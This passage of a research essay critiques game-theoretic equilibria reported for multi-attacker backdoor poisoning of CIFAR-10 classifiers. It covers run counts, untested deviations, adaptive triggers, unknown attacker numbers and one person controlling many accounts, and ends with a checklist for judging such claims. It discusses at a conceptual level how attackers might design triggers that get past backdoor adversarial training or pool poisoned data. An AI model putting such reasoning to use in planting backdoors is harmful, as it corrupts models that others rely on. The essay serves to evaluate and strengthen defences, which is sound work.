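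The number is so high because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half the runs give an ASR of 0% and half give 100%. An experimenter who knows how much the results vary between runs needs far fewer runs. The table lists the number of runs needed per cell for the same accuracy and confidence.

| Standard deviation between runs | Bernstein's inequality | Normal approximation |
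|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 95 | 9 |
| 10 points | 132 | 33 |
| 20 points | 280 | 132 |

Bernstein's inequality holds for any distribution with the stated standard deviation. The normal approximation assumes the averages follow a bell curve, which is optimistic for as few as nine runs. Both need some extra runs in practice, because the standard deviation is itself an estimate.

Neither Oxford paper on the game clearly reports this standard deviation for the undefended games. The two 2021 results suggest about 7 points if they come from the same game, though two numbers are a poor basis for an estimate. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard error of about 10 points, so the attackers' 9.3-point gap could easily be chance. With ten runs per cell, the standard error falls to about 3 points. The defender's 66.3-point gap is wide enough without extra runs, so it makes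 sense to use most of the training runs on the narrow gaps instead of dividing them equally among the cells.

Each repetition should also use new triggers. Datta and Shadbolt generated each attacker's trigger from a seed equal to the attacker's number, so the same five patterns appear in every game with random triggers of a given density. Retraining on those patterns would show how much the results depend on the network's random starting point, but not whether other random patterns do equally well. This matters because one of the five was the most successful in all three defended games.

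### Deviations nobody tested

If each of five attackers can choose any of ten labels and the defender can choose any of 50 pairs of architecture and defence, the matrix has 10⁵ × 50 = 5,000,000 cells. Checking a single pure profile is much cheaper, because only switches by one player, called deviations, matter. Wellman and colleagues give their number as the total number of strategies minus the number of players:

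5 × 10 + 50 − 6 = 94.

With ten runs per game, the profile and its 94 deviations would take 950 trained models.

From the saddle point, the attackers have 45 possible label switches and the defender has 49 other pairs of network and defence. The 2022 tables cover only one of these 94 deviations, in which the defender drops the defence. They have no results for the other three defences against this attack, or for any of the other nine networks. Without results for the 45 label switches, we can't tell whether separate attackers would keep the common label.

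If each attacker can also choose between two trigger types and three trigger densities, the number of deviations rises to 344. The tables still contain only one of them, because Datta and Shadbolt changed the trigger type and density for all five attackers at once.

An experimenter with little computing time could start with attackers 3 and 5, whose ASRs at the saddle point were only 12.9% and 13.9%. Trying every other label for these two takes 18 games. If either gained substantially by switching, the saddle point wouldn't be an equilibrium among separate attackers.

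If the attackers are interchangeable, the game with five different labels differs from the game with one matching pair only in that one attacker switches its label from "airplane" to "deer". Without the defence, the "airplane" attacker had an ASR of 3.4%, while the two "deer" attackers in the other game averaged 12.4%. With the defence, the figures were 9.8% and 18.9%. The difference of about nine points in both cases suggests that an attacker could gain by switching, and so that five different labels are not an equilibrium. But the attackers had different patterns, so they may not be interchangeable, and the gain is no larger than the likely error.

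When there is no defence, we can at least predict the effect of leaving the common label. In the experiments with a hundred attackers, the model seemed to assign each label to noisy images in proportion to how often the attackers used it. If the same holds with five attackers, one who left the common label would have an ASR of about 20%, far below the 89% or more that each had by staying.

### Mixed strategies and large crowds

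Mixed equilibria take many more runs to check than pure ones, because a player's average payoff depends on every combination the others might play. Suppose each of the five attackers randomises between two labels and the defender between two pairs. Covering every profile they might play takes 2⁶ = 64 runs. Testing the eight other labels for each attacker takes another 5 × 8 × 32 = 1,280, and testing the defender's 48 other pairs takes another 48 × 32 = 1,536. The total is 2,880 runs, compared with 95 for a pure profile.

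Even a hundred interchangeable attackers can distribute themselves over ten labels in about 4.3 trillion ways, too many to test without a shortcut. Wellman and colleagues describe one called twins reduction, in which one player chooses a strategy and all the others share one. The single attacker has ten choices and the other 99 have ten between them, which leaves 100 games for each defence. The reduction preserves every pure equilibrium in which all attackers do the same thing, because it still measures what one of them gains by switching. It can be badly wrong about mixed equilibria, so an experimenter would have to check those in the full game.

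Another shortcut is to estimate missing payoffs from neighbouring ones. In Wellman and colleagues' auction example, averaging the measured payoffs of two strategies gives 47.85 for the strategy halfway between them, while simulating that strategy gives 50.48.

The undefended games with random triggers show how much worse this can go with backdoors. Averaging the collective ASRs at ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.95 gives an estimate for ε = 0.55, which Datta and Shadbolt also measured:

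| Target labels | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.95 | Estimate for ε = 0.55 | Measured at ε = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 14.6 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 6.6 |
| Two the same | 17.5 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| All the same | 38.2 | 98.4 | 68.3 | 93.7 |

The estimate is 16 points too high in the top row and 25 points too low in the bottom row. Target labels are even harder to interpolate, because "frog" doesn't lie meaningfully between "deer" and "ship". Estimates like these can help in choosing which games to run next, but they shouldn't be used to determine an equilibrium.

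### Strategies missing from the matrix

Even perfect measurements of every cell would establish an equilibrium only among the listed strategies. All triggers in the six-row matrix have ε = 0.55. The attackers' team might do better against the defence by using denser triggers, but Datta and Shadbolt ran no defended games with them.

Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers don't adapt to one another and all use random pixels as triggers, although researchers have designed many other kinds. A real attacker who expects a particular defence can look for a trigger that the defence handles badly. Li, Zhao and colleagues studied federated attackers whose backdoors worked side by side, which shows how much a better trigger can change the payoffs.

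Suppose attackers develop a trigger to get past backdoor adversarial training. The first row of this table is the attackers' row at the saddle point, and the second is invented.

| | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Random triggers, common label** | 93.7 | 27.4 |
| **Adapted trigger** | 50 | 60 |

The defender now does better with the defence against random triggers but without it against the adapted one, so the matrix no longer has a saddle point. In the mixed equilibrium, the attackers use the adapted trigger 87% of the time and the defender trains without the defence 43% of the time. Adding this single row to the matrix raises the collective ASR at equilibrium from 27.4% to 55.7%.

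A new defence can overturn the result again. If it holds the ASR to 15% in both rows, the defender should always use it, and the ASR falls to that level until somebody finds a way round the defence.

To see whether a new strategy matters, the experimenter can first measure it against only the opponent's strategy at the original saddle point. The attackers' team has a reason to switch to a new attack only if that attack's collective ASR against the saddle-point defence exceeds 27.4%. The defender has a reason to switch only if a new defence brings the common-label attack's collective ASR below 27.4%. If a new strategy passes its test, the experimenter adds it to the matrix, measures the missing cells and solves the game again. Wellman and colleagues describe this cycle of solving and extending the game as a central part of the method. It is reasonable to stop once a serious search for new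 attacks and defences finds no worthwhile gain for either side, although this doesn't prove that none exists.

Attackers can also act after training. In separate experiments, Datta and Shadbolt let attackers add a small distortion to their test images, calculated from a model they had trained on their own data. These distortions reduced correct classification of triggered images to about chance, even with many attackers. With sparse triggers and little poison, stronger distortions also raised the ASR. The payoff matrix omits this option, so it may understate what attackers can achieve.

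### An unknown number of attackers

The defender usually doesn't know how many people are poisoning the data. This makes the game one of incomplete information, also called a Bayesian game, and the defender has to average over the possible numbers of attackers.

The 2021 CIFAR-10 results show how much this uncertainty matters. Agent augmentation, a defence that simulates additional attackers, reduced the collective attack success rate from 92.5% to 7.4% with one attacker and from 9.3% to 3.1% with a hundred. It also reduced clean accuracy by 13.7 points with one attacker and 3.5 points with a hundred.

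Let *q* be the probability of a lone attacker, and suppose that otherwise there are a hundred. The average effects of the defence, in percentage points, are

reduction in ASR = 85.1*q* + 6.2(1 − *q*) = 6.2 + 78.9*q*

loss of clean accuracy = 13.7*q* + 3.5(1 − *q*) = 3.5 + 10.2*q*.

| Probability of a lone attacker | Reduction in ASR | Loss of clean accuracy | Net gain if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
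| 0% | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 7.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 14.1 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 45.7 | 8.6 | 37.1 |
| 100% | 85.1 | 13.7 | 71.4 |

A defender who values a point of accuracy as much as a point of ASR should use the defence however likely a lone attacker is. If accuracy counts three times as much as ASR, the defence is worthwhile when the chance of a lone attacker is above 9%. If it counts five times as much, that chance must be above 41%.

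Datta and Shadbolt suggest that defenders who think several attackers are likely could concentrate on other aspects of robustness, but "likely" is too weak a condition. If there is a 90% chance of a hundred attackers and a 10% chance of one, an undefended model still has an expected ASR of 17.6%, and just over half of that comes from the lone-attacker case. On these figures, skipping the defence makes sense only if accuracy counts at least 1.8 times as much as ASR, and it must count for more still unless a lone attacker is very unlikely.

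They also warn that existing defences become less effective as the number of attackers grows, and call for more research on defences against several attackers. That advice is better supported, though agent augmentation was already effective at every number of attackers tested. If one, two, five, ten and a hundred attackers are equally likely, agent augmentation lowers the expected ASR by 30.5 points and clean accuracy by 8.5.

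These figures probably overstate the danger from a lone attacker with little data, because the lone attacker in the experiments had a hundred times as much poisoned data as each of the hundred attackers.

The possibility that nobody attacks makes a larger difference. Suppose there is either one attacker or none, and the defence lowers accuracy by 13.7 points in both cases. Even if accuracy and ASR count equally, the defence is then worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 13.7 / 85.1 = 16%.

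Attackers who share the defender's beliefs about the whole game should still expect more company than the defender does. Imagine a hundred potential attackers and a coin toss that decides whether all of them attack or just one, picked at random. The defender thinks a lone attacker has a probability of 50%, which gives an undefended model an expected ASR of 50.9%. But anyone who finds themselves attacking is far more likely to be part of the crowd. The probability of being alone is

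(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1%,

so the expected ASR for an attacker is only 10.1%. An attacker in this position has good reason to choose a trigger that works alongside others, even though the defender has good reason to prepare for a lone attacker.

### One attacker with many accounts

The defender may be able to count contributors, but a hundred accounts could belong to one person. Datta and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their experiments, which assume that separate attackers don't cooperate.

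The owner of a hundred accounts has no reason to let them compete. They can all use the same trigger and label, which amounts to one attack with a hundred times as much data. They could also use different random triggers with a common label, which gave a hundred attackers an ASR of 99.8% in 2022. The 9.3% from the 2021 experiments would be a very poor forecast for either case.

The equilibrium test also changes when one person owns several accounts, because the owner can switch several labels at once. Five separate attackers who each choose one of ten labels have 45 possible switches between them, but one person with five accounts has 10⁵ − 1 = 99,999. The owner may therefore easily improve an arrangement that no single account could improve.

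The owner also has a different payoff. If one working backdoor is enough, the payoff is the highest ASR among the accounts rather than the mean. At the saddle point of the six-row matrix, the highest ASR is 51.7% and the mean is 27.4%.

Additional accounts may even give an attacker more influence over the data. In the experiments, attackers divided a fixed share of the joint dataset equally. If a real system gave each account an equal part, someone with nine of ten accounts would control 90% of that share. Per-account limits prevent this only if accounts are difficult to open.

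A defender deciding whether to defend should set *q* to the probability that one person is in control, however many accounts there are. Suppose the defender puts the chance of a single suspicious account at 1%, but thinks that one in ten apparent crowds is really one person. Then *q* is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.9%. If accuracy and ASR count equally, the net gain from agent augmentation rises from 3.4 to 10.2 points.

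### A poison rate that doesn't match its formula

Checking an equilibrium also means checking that the games are the ones described. The 2022 tables state that each of the five attackers had a real poison rate of 0.005, or 0.5% of the joint dataset. The formula and base settings in the main text give a much higher figure:

(1 − 0.1) × 0.55 / 5 = 0.099.

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, so each attacker would poison either 300 or 5,940 of them. Together, the five attackers would poison either 2.5% or almost half of the dataset.

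The appendix resolves most of the discrepancy. Datta and Shadbolt base the rate on the largest number of attackers in the experiment, which was a hundred, so the calculation becomes

(1 − 0.1) × 0.55 / 100 = 0.00495,

which rounds to 0.005. The figure in the tables is therefore probably right.

However, the appendix lists a defender's share of 50%, for which the formula gives a real poison rate of 0.00275, or 165 images per attacker. The appendix also lists a real poison rate of 0.005, but for attackers who poison everything they contribute rather than 55% of it.

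The shares in the main text don't add up either. If each of the five attackers contributes as much as one of a hundred would, they supply 4.5% of the data and the defender supplies 10%, which leaves 85.5% unaccounted for. The remainder may be clean data that counts as the defender's, which would make the defender's real share 95.5%. The defence's triggers could then have been in almost 48% of the training images, instead of 5% or 25%. Anyone trying to reproduce the 27.4% at the saddle point would need to know which of these proportions was used.

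### A checklist for published equilibria

1. Check that choosing one row of the matrix rules out the others, and that each entry is the payoff of a strategy the players could actually use.
2. Look for repeated runs with new seeds and new triggers. The gap between the best and second-best choice should be more than twice the likely error.
3. Count the ways in which one player could switch alone, and see how many of them the experimenters measured.
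4. Find out whether anyone has tried to design an attack against the equilibrium defence, or a better defence against the equilibrium attack.
5. Add clean accuracy to the defender's payoff and see whether the best choice changes.
6. Repeat the calculation for a lone attacker, for no attacker and for one person who controls all the accounts.
7. Work out the number of poisoned images per attacker from the stated settings, and compare it with the number in the results.
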